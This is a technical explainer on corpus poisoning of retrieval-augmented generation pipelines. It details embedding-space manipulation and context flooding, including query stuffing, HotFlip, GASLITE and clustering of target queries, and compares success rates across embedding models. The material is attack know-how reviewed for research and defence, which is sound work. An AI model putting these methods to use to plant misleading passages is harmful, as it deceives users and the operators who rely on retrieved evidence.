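# Embedding-space manipulation and context flooding in retrieval pipelines for language models

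## How does a document reach a language model through retrieval, and who can add one?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, the corpus, and the passages it finds are given to a language model along with the user's question. Developers use RAG because a model's training data doesn't include later events or a company's private files, and because models tend to produce fewer made-up claims when they are given relevant text. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor all use RAG.

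Anyone who can add text to the corpus can influence the model's answers without changing the model. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents written so that the retriever fetches them for chosen queries. One technique is embedding-space manipulation, in which the attacker writes text whose numerical representation is close to those of queries it does not answer, so that the search ranks it highly. Another is context flooding, in which the attacker fills the limited space for retrieved passages with many poisoned passages or long ones, so that genuine passages never reach the model.

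Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, distinguish corpus poisoning from training-data poisoning. In corpus poisoning, the attacker changes only the documents that the system searches, not the retriever. A poisoned passage stops working once the operator removes it from the index, but poisoned training data alters a model's parameters, so its effects can remain after the data is deleted.

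### From file to prompt

A water pump manufacturer might have a support assistant that answers from manuals, help pages and closed support tickets. To add a manual of 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), software first collects the file and extracts its text, a step called ingestion. Depending on the extraction tool, the extracted text can include words that no human reader would see, such as white letters on a white page.

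Next the system cuts the text into chunks (also called passages here), which it indexes and retrieves individually. The default in OpenAI's *vector stores* reference is 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring chunks. Developers can set the maximum chunk size anywhere from 100 to 4,096 tokens. With the defaults, the manual becomes nine chunks, and all of its text except the first and last 400 tokens appears in two of them. One document can therefore supply several candidates for the same query.

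A chunk is also separated from the surrounding text, so the retriever ranks it only by its own words unless the pipeline adds context. Anthropic's engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter but names neither the company nor the quarter. The post's remedy is to have a language model write a short description of each chunk's place in its document and to index that description with the chunk.

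An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector), so that similar texts get nearby vectors. A vector database stores the results. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps, which are all done beforehand, the offline indexing phase. The online phase starts when somebody asks a question.

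Suppose a customer asks how long the pump's warranty lasts. The system embeds the question, compares the result with the stored vectors and takes the nearest chunks. Many pipelines also run a keyword search, often with BM25, a formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Anthropic recommends combining the two searches because embeddings can miss an exact string such as an error code. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes two weights that developers use to balance them. Some pipelines add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate chunk together and reorders the candidates. In Anthropic's tests, the first search returned 150 chunks and the reranker kept 20.

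The remaining chunks go to context assembly, which selects, orders and truncates them to fit the evidence budget, the number of tokens that the prompt allots to retrieved text. The file-search tool that OpenAI documented for its Assistants interface passes on at most 20 chunks of 800 tokens by default, or 16,000 tokens of evidence. Research set-ups often allow less. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the model five passages from corpora of up to 8.8 million. Chunks therefore compete for a few places, however large the corpus is. The selected chunks enter the prompt together with the customer's question, and the model may treat them as trusted context, as Palanisamy and colleagues point out.

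Some applications do not need retrieval. Anthropic suggests placing the whole corpus in the prompt if it is below 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages. An attacker then has no ranking to manipulate, but any document the attacker has planted still reaches the model.

### The ranking rule

Let f be the model that embeds queries and g the model that embeds passages; some retrievers use a single model for both. The score of passage p for query q is

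score(q, p) = sim(f(q), g(p))

and the retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. The function sim is usually one of two. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors. With θ for the angle between vectors u and v:

dot product: u · v = ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

cosine similarity: (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = cos θ

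Length here means the magnitude of the vector, not the number of words in the passage. The query vector's length multiplies every passage's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. A passage vector's length affects the ranking under the dot product but not under cosine similarity.

Cosine and dot-product retrievers can rank the same passages differently. In a two-dimensional example, the query's vector is (1, 0), passage A's is (0.8, 0.6) and passage B's is (1.5, 2). A cosine retriever ranks A first because A is closer to the query's direction, with a cosine of 0.8 against 0.6 for B. A dot-product retriever ranks B first because B's vector is two and a half times as long as A's, which raises its dot product with the query to 1.5, against 0.8 for A. Someone who writes a passage for a dot-product retriever can therefore gain from a longer vector as well as from one closer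 to the query's direction.

Neither formula has a term for whether a passage is true, whether it helps to answer the question, or whether its author deserves trust. Closeness of vectors stands in for relevance because developers usually train these models contrastively, which draws matching pairs of texts together in the vector space and pushes other texts away. They trained the retrievers DPR and ANCE on labelled pairs of questions and passages, and Contriever, which appears repeatedly in the attack literature, on unlabelled text. Closeness works well as a substitute for relevance when authors mean to inform a reader, but it offers no protection against an author who writes a passage to score highly.

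Zou and colleagues tested the crudest version of such writing, a passage that contains only the target question. They added five of these per question to a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and used Contriever as the retriever. The added passages took all of the top five places.

The rule also depends only on relative scores. A poisoned passage needs only to score higher than the k-th best genuine passage, which may be easy where the corpus holds little on the subject. Developers can set a minimum score (the default in OpenAI's file-search tool was zero), but this removes weak matches, not passages that an attacker has written to score highly.

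### Who can write to the corpus

Many people can add text to a retrieval corpus without breaking into anything. At the pump manufacturer, every customer who files a ticket contributes to the corpus once the ticket closes. An assistant that indexes a mailbox takes in text from anyone who has the address. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) names Wikipedia, open-source documentation, Reddit comments, customer-service records and ordinary web pages as sources that outsiders can write to. For private collections, *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) mentions notes by a hospital's medical staff. Any employee with permission to save files to an indexed folder can also add text.

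Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and they argue that a few edits would be enough for their attack. An edit affects the system only if it is still in place when the system copies the page.

People who can add documents to a corpus usually cannot read the rest of it. A customer who files a ticket, for example, cannot see other customers' tickets. Zou and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus, and Zou and colleagues also assume the attacker has no access to the model that writes the answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 64 papers that mainly propose attacks. In 42 of them, the attacker's first step is to plant content before retrieval.

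Two standard security catalogues list the weakness. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* in its list of ten risks to language-model applications. The entry covers data leaks, the reconstruction of text from embeddings, and poisoning, which it says can come from insiders, prompts, data seeding or unverified data providers. Its example is a job applicant, an outsider whom the operator has invited to submit a document, whose résumé contains hidden instructions for the screening system. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, technique AML.T0070 in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is closer to embedding-space manipulation because its definition includes content that would always surface for a specific query. Neither entry mentions the displacement of genuine passages.

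### What the attacker knows

Attackers with the same permission to add documents can differ greatly in what they know. Their knowledge of the embedding model and of the queries matters most.

A white-box attacker has the embedding model's weights and can compute how any change of wording moves a passage's vector. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but papers differ on what else it can do. The black-box attacker in Arzanipour and colleagues can query the system and observe its outputs. The one in Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever at all, so a successful attack in that setting is evidence of what a weaker attacker can do.

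White-box access is a plausible assumption for many systems because they run on public models. ChatRTX, a retrieval application from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a freely downloadable embedding model by default. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that seven of the ten best retrievers at the time of their study were open models, and that one small open model, MiniLM-L6, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025. The attacker still has to find out or guess which model a given system uses.

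Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge about queries. At the highest level, the attacker knows the exact wording, for instance "How long is the warranty on the pump?" At the middle level, the attacker knows only the topic, can collect or invent sample questions about the pump, and hopes that the passage will also be retrieved for phrasings outside the sample. At the lowest level, the attacker knows almost nothing and wants the passage to be retrieved for queries of every kind. Ben-Tov and Sharif regard the middle level as the realistic one, because someone with a message about a product or a public figure cares about questions on that subject and cannot control how people phrase them. Query rewriting, which OpenAI's file-search tool performs before it searches, makes exact knowledge even harder to get because the retriever may embed different text from what the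 user typed.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows about the retriever, but a study also makes assumptions about what the attacker knows of users' questions. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the retriever but has the exact wording of the target question. Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who has the retriever's weights but only a sample from a broad range of questions.

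### How studies measure an attack

Appeared@k is the share of queries for which at least one poisoned passage is in the top k. Attack success rate is the share of target queries for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Papers use these names differently. Zhong and colleagues call appeared@k "attack success rate", mostly with k = 20, and their main experiments don't include an answering model.

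Attack success rate also depends on what counts as a match. Zou and colleagues count a success when the attacker's chosen answer appears anywhere in the model's output. They also checked outputs by hand and found broadly similar results. For GPT-4 in the black-box setting, on the Natural Questions dataset, the automatic count gave 97% and the manual count 92%.

The poisoning rate is the share of passages in a corpus that are poisoned. Five poisoned passages among the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions corpus make a rate of about 0.0002%. The rate depends heavily on corpus size: when Zhong and colleagues inserted the same 50 passages into different corpora, the rate was roughly 0.0006% in a web collection of 8.8 million passages but 0.2% in a scientific one of 25,000. Because an attacker has to write and place each passage, the count is often more informative than the rate.

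Retrieval and answers can come apart, and Zou and colleagues' comparison of simpler attacks makes the gap plain. With five poisoned passages per question and five places in the top-k, they obtained these results on Natural Questions:

| Content of the poisoned passages | Share of the five places taken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless strings optimised for retrieval, by the method of Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
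| A false account that supports the chosen answer, with no text added to raise its rank | 48% | 69% |

The first two kinds of passage took up nearly all of the context but changed almost no answers to the attacker's choice, because they gave the model no reason to prefer that answer. The false accounts took fewer than half the places but changed far more answers, since one persuasive passage can be enough. A poisoned passage cannot change the model's answer if the model never receives it, so the attack success rate cannot exceed appeared@k, provided that k is the number of chunks that reach the prompt. How far the rate falls below appeared@k depends on the passage's content.

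## How can a passage be placed close to queries it does not answer?

The simplest method is query stuffing, in which the attacker copies the target query into the passage. To make a false claim about a pump's warranty rank highly, an attacker could add the question "How long is the warranty on the pump?" to the passage containing the claim. Because similar texts get nearby vectors, the added question moves the passage's vector towards the query's, whatever else the passage contains.

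Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how often adding a known query to a passage gets the passage retrieved for that query. They sampled 50 queries from MS MARCO, a dataset of real search queries and 8.8 million web passages. For each query, they added one passage to the corpus, a toxic statement on an arbitrary subject, either alone or followed by the query. With the embedding model MiniLM, the statement alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with the query. Adding the query raised the average to 0.62 and put the passage in the top ten for a third of the queries. Across the nine models studied, this share ranged from 31% to 96%, while the statement alone never reached the top ten. Repeating the query to fill the available space worked less well than including it once.

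Stuffing is much weaker when the attacker knows only the topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including mortgages and Harry Potter, gave the attacker half of the MS MARCO queries on each, and measured success on the other half. One passage stuffed with the sample queries reached the top ten for none of the held-out queries on eight of the nine models, and for 16% on the ninth, Contriever. This is probably because the 100 tokens allowed for stuffing hold only a dozen or so short questions, and because the model embeds the list as a single text, whose vector is not necessarily near the middle of the separate questions' vectors.

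Adding fluent text on the topic works only a little better. In another test on the E5 model, Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model summarise the top-ranked genuine passages for the sample queries and appended the summaries to the attacker's message. Ten such passages reached the top ten for 18% of held-out Harry Potter queries and 2% of mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for passages optimised directly for the embedding model.

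### Aiming at the average query

To optimise a passage, the attacker needs a quantity to maximise. Let t(q) be the score of the k-th best genuine passage for query q, which a poisoned passage p has to beat. With a sample of n queries, the attacker would ideally maximise

the share of queries qᵢ for which sim(f(qᵢ), g(p)) > t(qᵢ)

This is impractical for two reasons. The attacker cannot compute t(q), because it depends on genuine passages that the attacker cannot read. The share also moves in jumps: most small changes of wording leave it exactly where it was, so it gives no hint of which changes are steps in the right direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replace it with the average score, which changes smoothly with the passage's vector:

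(1/n) Σ f(qᵢ) · g(p) = m · g(p), where m = (1/n) Σ f(qᵢ)

The two expressions are equal because the dot product is linear, so a text's average score across the queries equals the dot product of its embedding with m, the mean of the query embeddings. (For a cosine retriever, one first scales every vector to length 1.) However many sample queries the attacker has, the task is to write one text whose embedding has the largest possible dot product with m.

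The attacker can optimize the new objective without knowing the corpus, because only the thresholds t(q) depended on the genuine passages. The attacker now maximizes the passage's average score across queries. Some of this effort is wasted, since the objective also rewards a higher score on queries where the passage already exceeds the threshold or has no chance of exceeding it.

In practice the substitute works well. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks, the share of held-out queries with the passage in the top ten rose with the objective. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues maximised the same average score for 50 passages, using questions from Natural Questions, and then inserted the passages into collections not used in the optimisation. The passages reached the top 20 for 94% of queries in a financial collection and 70% in a collection of arguments. Both figures are for Contriever, the easiest to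 attack of the five single-vector retrievers they tested, so they are not typical.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example, two target queries have vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and two genuine passages, A and B, have vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). Every vector has length 1, so dot product and cosine give the same scores. Passage A scores 0.8 on the first query and 0 on the second, while passage B scores 0 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

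The mean of the two queries is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes (0.894, 0.447) when scaled to length 1. The attacker wants to place the poisoned passage at this point, where it scores 0.894 on both queries and ranks first for both, although it doesn't exactly match either. The table adds a third query, (0, 1), which the attacker did not target, and a copy of the poisoned passage with a vector three times as long.

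| Passage | Query (1, 0) | Query (0.6, 0.8) | Untargeted query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine A | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Genuine B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Poisoned, at the normalised mean | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Poisoned, three times as long, dot product | 2.68 | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Poisoned, three times as long, cosine | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.447 |

With its vector at the original length, the poisoned passage ranks below B for the untargeted query. Tripling the vector's length makes no difference to a cosine retriever, but a dot-product retriever now ranks the passage first for that query too, with a score of 1.34 to B's 1.0. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that in theory a long enough vector would be retrieved for any query. This holds only for queries at less than a right angle to the passage. For a query at more than a right angle, such as (0, −1), the passage's score is negative and extra length lowers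 it further.

An attacker cannot set a vector's length directly, since the embedding model computes the vector from the passage's words. But optimising a passage against a dot-product retriever tends to find words that produce long vectors. One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's test queries asks for the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse. On Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever further trained by its developers on MS MARCO, the best genuine passage scored 1.97 and the query scored 2.36 against itself. The optimised passage scored 4.29, so its vector must be at least 1.8 times as long as the query's.

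A passage at the mean of the target queries works best when those queries lie close together, as queries on a single topic often do. If the angle between two queries is θ, a passage halfway between them has a cosine similarity of cos(θ/2) with each. If genuine passages score 0.8, the halfway passage outranks them for both queries as long as the angle is below about 74 degrees. When the queries are at right angles, it scores only 0.707 and ranks below them for both.

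### From a target vector to words

The attacker can compute m exactly but has to submit text, and most points in the vector space are not the embedding of any text. There are too many possible texts to try them all. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ different passages of 30 tokens. The attacker also cannot adjust a passage by arbitrarily small amounts, as they could a vector, because each word must be either replaced or left as it is.

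Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a method from 2018 for fooling text classifiers. An embedding model first turns each token into a vector of its own and then combines these token vectors into the embedding of the passage. Someone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the passage's score with respect to one token's vector, which gives the direction in which a small change of that vector would raise the score fastest. If e_old is the vector of the current token and e_new that of a possible substitute, then

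estimated gain = (e_new − e_old) · gradient

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token's vector is (0.1, 0.3), a substitute at (0.5, 0.1) has an estimated gain of 1.0, and one at (0.3, 0.6) has an estimated gain of 0.1. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, which takes far less computation than running the model once per candidate.

The estimate is rough, because it treats the score as a straight line and a change of word is a large jump. In a test by Su and colleagues, the gradient identified the best substitute only 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and tests the shortlisted tokens exactly. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, set out the procedure of Zhong and colleagues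 as follows:

1. Start from a random passage.
2. Pick one token position at random and compute the gradient there.
3. Shortlist the substitutes with the highest estimated gains (100 in their implementation).
4. Put each of these into the passage in turn and compute the actual score.
5. Keep the best one if it beats the current passage. Otherwise change nothing. Then return to step 2, for up to 5,000 rounds.

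Zhong and colleagues took their starting passages from the corpus, but the choice of starting text made little difference. With ten passages against Contriever, starting from a row of blank placeholders instead lowered the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top 20 from 98.1% to 95.8%. The passages could also be short. Against Contriever-MS, 50 passages of 20 tokens each did as well as 50 of 100 tokens, but shortening them to 10 tokens lowered the success rate from about 80% to 64%.

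This search produces a string of unrelated words, which has no meaning on its own to a reader or a language model. To add a message, Zhong and colleagues fixed a sentence of misinformation at the start of the passage and optimised only the words after it, but these passages were retrieved much less often. Against Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84% of held-out questions without the fixed sentence and 12% with it. With ten passages, the rate fell from 98% to 60%.

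Li and colleagues reran the code and got broadly the same results, with one large exception. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5% for a single passage against Contriever-MS, but the rerun gave 48%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original paper but had received no reply from its authors. Only the lower figure would suggest that the further training on MS MARCO strongly protects against single passages.

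### What later methods fixed

HotFlip in this form took Li and colleagues about four hours on one graphics processor to generate a single 50-token passage, mostly because the code computed gradients for each query separately. They cut the time to 15 minutes by replacing the queries in each batch with their mean embedding, as in the formula above, and making other changes to how the code handled batches. For a fixed set of queries, both calculations give the same total under the dot product, so the shortcut loses nothing in principle. In their tests, the faster version did slightly better than the original code against ANCE and against DPR trained on several datasets. Against Contriever, it did slightly worse with one passage, and its results varied much more from run to run.

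Another weakness of HotFlip is that it chooses positions at random, so it may return to a position where no substitute helps and repeat the same failed tests. It also uses its whole shortlist on one position, when better substitutions may be available elsewhere in the passage. Su and colleagues' method, approximate greedy gradient descent, spreads the shortlist over all positions. With 30 positions and 150 exact tests, it tries the five most promising substitutes at each position, where HotFlip would try 150 at one. If none improves the score, it moves on to the next five at each position, so it does not repeat tests. When the two methods' shortlists were compared on the same passages, the new method's contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, against less than 13% for HotFlip's.

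How much this helps depends on the retriever. With one passage aimed at questions from Natural Questions, the share of queries that returned the passage in the top 20 rose from 66% to 81% on ANCE but only from 91% to 93% on Contriever. A search that drew its candidates at random already reached 80% on Contriever, so a better method can improve little on that retriever.

Su and colleagues' success rates are not comparable with earlier ones, because they searched samples of 10,000 passages instead of whole corpora. They reported a 66% success rate for HotFlip against ANCE, whereas Zhong and colleagues reported 1% for one passage with the same retriever, dataset and top-20 cutoff, a result that Li and colleagues confirmed. Zhong and colleagues' passages were longer and went through more rounds of optimisation, which should have raised their success rate, so most of the gap probably comes from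 their larger corpus of 2.7 million passages. A sample of 10,000 contains fewer genuine passages that match a query well, so the score a poisoned passage has to beat is much lower.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found a different kind of problem, which arises when the optimised tokens are converted to text. HotFlip works on a list of tokens, but an attacker who edits a web page or files a support ticket submits a string of characters, which the retriever's tokeniser may split into different tokens. For example, if the search ends with the fragments "pum" and "p" side by side, the tokeniser may read them as the single token "pump", which has a different vector, so the indexed passage is no longer the one the attacker optimised. Zhong and colleagues' method can also select reserved tokens, such as the mask marker used in training, but a careful system treats these as ordinary characters when they appear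 in a document.

These losses can be large. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested Zhong and colleagues' method on single known queries, inserting the passages as text with a fixed message in front. The method did worse than plain query stuffing on three of the nine models (E5, GTR-T5 and Contriever). On Contriever, the optimised passage reached the top ten for 49% of queries, compared with 96% for the stuffed one. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to re-tokenisation. They also note that the earlier study assumed an attacker who controls the tokens directly, so its success rates probably overstate what an attacker who can only submit text would achieve with the same method.

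The GASLITE algorithm places a fixed message at the start of the passage and optimises about 100 tokens after it, starting from ordinary text that a small language model has generated to follow the message. In each round it averages the gradients of 50 variants of the current passage, each with one random token changed. This average is a better guide to which substitutions will help than the gradient at a single wording. The algorithm then picks 20 positions at random and works through them in turn. For each position it uses the averaged gradient to draw up a shortlist of substitutions, discards those whose tokens would change if the text were written out and tokenised again, calculates the exact effect of each of the rest, and keeps the best. One round of gradients can therefore yield up to 20 substitutions, compared with at most one in HotFlip. Producing a passage aimed at E5 takes about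 55 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

To find out what each part contributes, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed them in turn. They aimed one passage at E5 and at the sample queries on Harry Potter, and averaged five runs:

| Version of the algorithm | Share of sample queries with the passage in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85% |
| One substitution per round | 81% |
| No check for re-tokenisation | 74% |
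| No averaging of gradients | 71% |
| Separate score for each query instead of the mean, and no averaging of gradients | 7% |

The mean and the separate scores are mathematically the same target, so the last row doesn't show that the mean is better. Scoring each query separately is much slower, and Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that they tuned their code for the mean. The table measures success on queries the attacker already had, so it compares versions of the search but doesn't predict success on new queries. For single known queries, the complete algorithm ranked its passage first every time on all nine models.

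Including a fixed message also reduced GASLITE's success less than it had reduced that of Zhong and colleagues' attack. Over three topics, passages with the message in front reached the top ten for 53% of the sample queries, compared with 59% for passages without it. This difference was much smaller than the variation between topics and runs. One reason for the smaller drop may be that GASLITE keeps its 100 optimised tokens in addition to the message.

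### Dividing the queries among several passages

An attacker who can add several passages can aim them at different points. In the two-dimensional example, where the two queries are at right angles, the attacker loses both with a single passage between them but can win both by aiming one passage at each. With a larger sample, the attacker has to choose which queries each passage should cover.

Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They show that it contains the set-cover problem, where the task is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Attackers therefore settle for a good division. Zhong and colleagues, and later Ben-Tov and Sharif, used k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters around their means. The attacker then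 runs the optimisation once per cluster to get one passage for each.

K-means suits this purpose because it keeps squared distances within each cluster small. For vectors of length 1 at an angle θ,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so queries that are close by distance also have a high cosine, and a passage near their mean scores well on all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means with other clustering algorithms and with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the query whose vector would beat the thresholds of the most other queries. K-means did best overall. The greedy method was slightly ahead on some models when the attacker had few passages, but it needs the genuine passages' scores, which an outsider does not have.

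The gain from clustering is clearest for retrievers on which a single passage has little effect. On Natural Questions with ANCE, Zhong and colleagues got a poisoned passage into the top 20 for 1% of held-out questions using one passage, 15% using ten and 34% using fifty. Li and colleagues' rerun gave almost identical figures. With 500 passages, every model in the original study returned a poisoned passage for at least half of the questions. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of passages, since each needs its own search. On one graphics processor, 500 passages would take 2,000 hours at four hours each, or 125 hours at 15 minutes each.

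### Changing the vectors first and the words afterwards

Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, avoid the word-by-word search and do not assume that the attacker has sample queries. They target an existing document and try to produce a text that shares its embedding but few of its words. Queries that retrieve the original should then also retrieve the imitation.

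Their method uses the vectors that the retriever produces for the individual tokens of a document, each of which reflects the token's context. Li, Lupart and colleagues first train a reconstruction model to turn these vectors back into text, which it does with about 99% of tokens correct for most of the retrievers they tested. For each target document they then train a small network that alters the vectors, so as to minimise

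loss = squared distance from the original vectors − min(token difference, 5)

The distance term keeps the altered vectors near the originals. The token difference measures how unlikely the reconstruction model is to return the original words, and subtracting it rewards the network for changing them. It is capped at 5 because it otherwise has no upper limit, and the network could keep lowering the loss by making the words more different while the vectors drifted away from the target. After training, the reconstruction model converts the altered vectors into text.

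Because the network changes all the vectors together, ordinary gradient descent works and there are no substitutions to test. In an attack on the retriever SimLM, generating a passage took about two minutes, roughly a quarter of the time the accelerated HotFlip code needed. This speed also makes it practical to produce such passages for training sturdier retrievers. The text is also less jumbled, with an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) of 231 on Natural Questions, compared with about 8,000 for HotFlip. Li, Lupart and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it rated 94% of the passages as not answering the question for which SimLM had retrieved the original. Three human experts read 30 of the method's passages from the various datasets and reached the same verdict in 90% of cases.

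Here the attacker needs documents to imitate instead of sample queries. To attack a whole collection, Li, Lupart and colleagues cluster its documents and imitate the one nearest the centre of each cluster. Their passages are meant to be useless to the reader, and the method does not reserve space for a message. An attacker could use it to push genuine passages down the ranking, but would have to modify it to plant a chosen answer.

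Li, Lupart and colleagues describe their attack as about as effective as HotFlip. This is fair for the top 50 results, where each method leads on some of the six datasets. In the top ten, HotFlip did better on all six, with 77% against 49% on Natural Questions. A pipeline that passes only five or ten chunks to the language model would therefore let through fewer passages from their method, which is the faster of the two. Part of the shortfall may come from the last step, which reconstructs text from the vectors that the network optimised. The retriever embeds this text, and any mismatch with the optimised vectors can move the passage away from its target.

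## How many passages does it take, and which embedding models resist?

An attacker who knew the exact question needed only one passage on each of the nine embedding models that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested. An attacker who knows only the topic usually needs several, and success depends heavily on the model. With ten passages per topic, average success ranged from 27% to 100% across models. On seven of the nine models, an attacker who knew almost nothing about the queries reached the top ten for fewer than one query in five, even with a hundred passages.

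These figures come from the GASLITE attack. The nine models have public weights and 23 to 125 million parameters, which makes them small enough to embed a large corpus with little compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif added the passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. They measured success on queries the attacker had not seen, except where the attacker knew the exact query.

### Success by what the attacker knows

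GASLITE's passage ranked first for every known query, so the models differed on that test only under the older method of Zhong and colleagues. That method's passages reached the top ten for all queries on four models, but for only 27% of queries on GTR-T5.

In the tests by topic, the attacker's message was a negative opinion about the topic, such as a complaint that mortgages trap people in debt. The table gives the average appeared@10 over the eight topics, then the results for a much broader attack, in which the attacker had a random sample of 25,000 queries on all subjects. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the passages from the broader attack on about 7,000 other queries.

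| Model | Scoring | Known topic, 1 passage | Known topic, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99% | 100% | 54% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51% | 79% | 19% |
| E5 | cosine | 43% | 70% | 10% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29% | 61% | 13% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 25% | 56% | 6% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17% | 45% | 3% |
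| MiniLM | cosine | 12% | 38% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5% | 27% | 0.5% |

Ten passages are about 0.0001% of the corpus, yet on six of the nine models they reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on a topic. GASLITE's success rate averaged a little over 60% across the models, compared with 16% for Zhong and colleagues' method and 1% for query stuffing.

Some of the unseen queries closely resembled ones in the attacker's sample, which could have inflated the results. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked the 30% of unseen queries that were least similar to any in the sample separately. Success fell from 64% to 57% for the iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so near-duplicates account for only a small part of the attack's success.

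The models' resistance also depends on how many results the pipeline retrieves. With ten poisoned passages per topic, at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine models. A pipeline that passes 100 or more candidates to a reranker would therefore nearly always include a poisoned one, and the reranker would determine whether it reached the language model.

The broad attack is much harder. Its success rate is between 5 and 20% on only four of the nine models, although Ben-Tov and Sharif give that range for most models. The rate is far higher on the two versions of Contriever and below 4% on the other three models. The older method stayed below 6% on every model, and stuffing achieved almost nothing except on Arctic, where it reached 8%. GASLITE takes 55 minutes per passage for E5, so at that rate a hundred passages would occupy a consumer graphics card for almost four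 days.

Attack success also depends on the corpus and its queries. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the broad attack on Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO, success rose from 10% to 45% on E5 and from 13% to 41% on ANCE, but only from 0.9% to 4% on MiniLM. They attribute the rise to MS MARCO's more difficult range of queries. The Natural Questions corpus is also less than a third the size of MS MARCO's, which is another likely reason.

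### A test with strong competitors

On some topics, many genuine passages compete for the top places. To test such a case, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and had a language model write 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask. They gave the attacker half the questions. They also expanded MS MARCO with 200 passages promoting real brands, including direct answers to such questions and the brands' own advertising copy.

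With E5 as the retriever, ten copies of a plain advertisement for the invented brand never reached the top ten for the other half of the questions. Ten passages with optimised words after the same advertisement reached the top ten for 76.2% of those questions. Passages mentioning the iPhone or its maker, of which the corpus held about 115,000, did so about as often. Real buyers' questions might be harder to target, because one language model wrote both halves of the question set, and its questions are probably more alike than those of real buyers.

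The established brands lost little visibility. The share of questions with an iPhone passage in the top ten fell from 77.5% to 75%, the share for Google's Pixel fell from 68.8% to 65%, and Samsung's Galaxy stayed at 82.5%. These figures measure only whether a brand appears in the top ten. A brand that fell from five of the ten places to one would show no change, so the test doesn't measure how many genuine passages the attack displaced.

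### Telling a resistant model from a failed search

An attack may have a low success rate because no single vector lies close enough to many queries, or because such a vector exists but the attack failed to find words that produce it. To separate these explanations, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated what they call the "perfect" attack. They clustered the sample queries as usual, but inserted each cluster's mean vector directly into the index, without any corresponding text. For dot-product models, they scaled these vectors to a length that only 1% of genuine passage vectors exceed.

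The simulation is a reference point rather than a strict upper limit, because another way of dividing the queries might work better and real poisoned passages can have longer vectors than the simulated ones. In the tests by topic, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every model.

In the broad attack, the comparison divides the models that seemed resistant into two groups. On MiniLM, a hundred ideal vectors reached the top ten for only 1.3% of queries, against 0.9% for GASLITE's text, and on aMPNet the figures were 1.1% and 0.5%. A better search for words could gain almost nothing on these two models without a better choice of targets, because the queries are too spread out. On E5, ideal vectors succeeded for 47% of queries and text for 10%, and on Arctic the figures were 81% and 19%. Much of the apparent resistance of E5 and Arctic comes from the difficulty of finding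 the right words, and a stronger search method could remove it.

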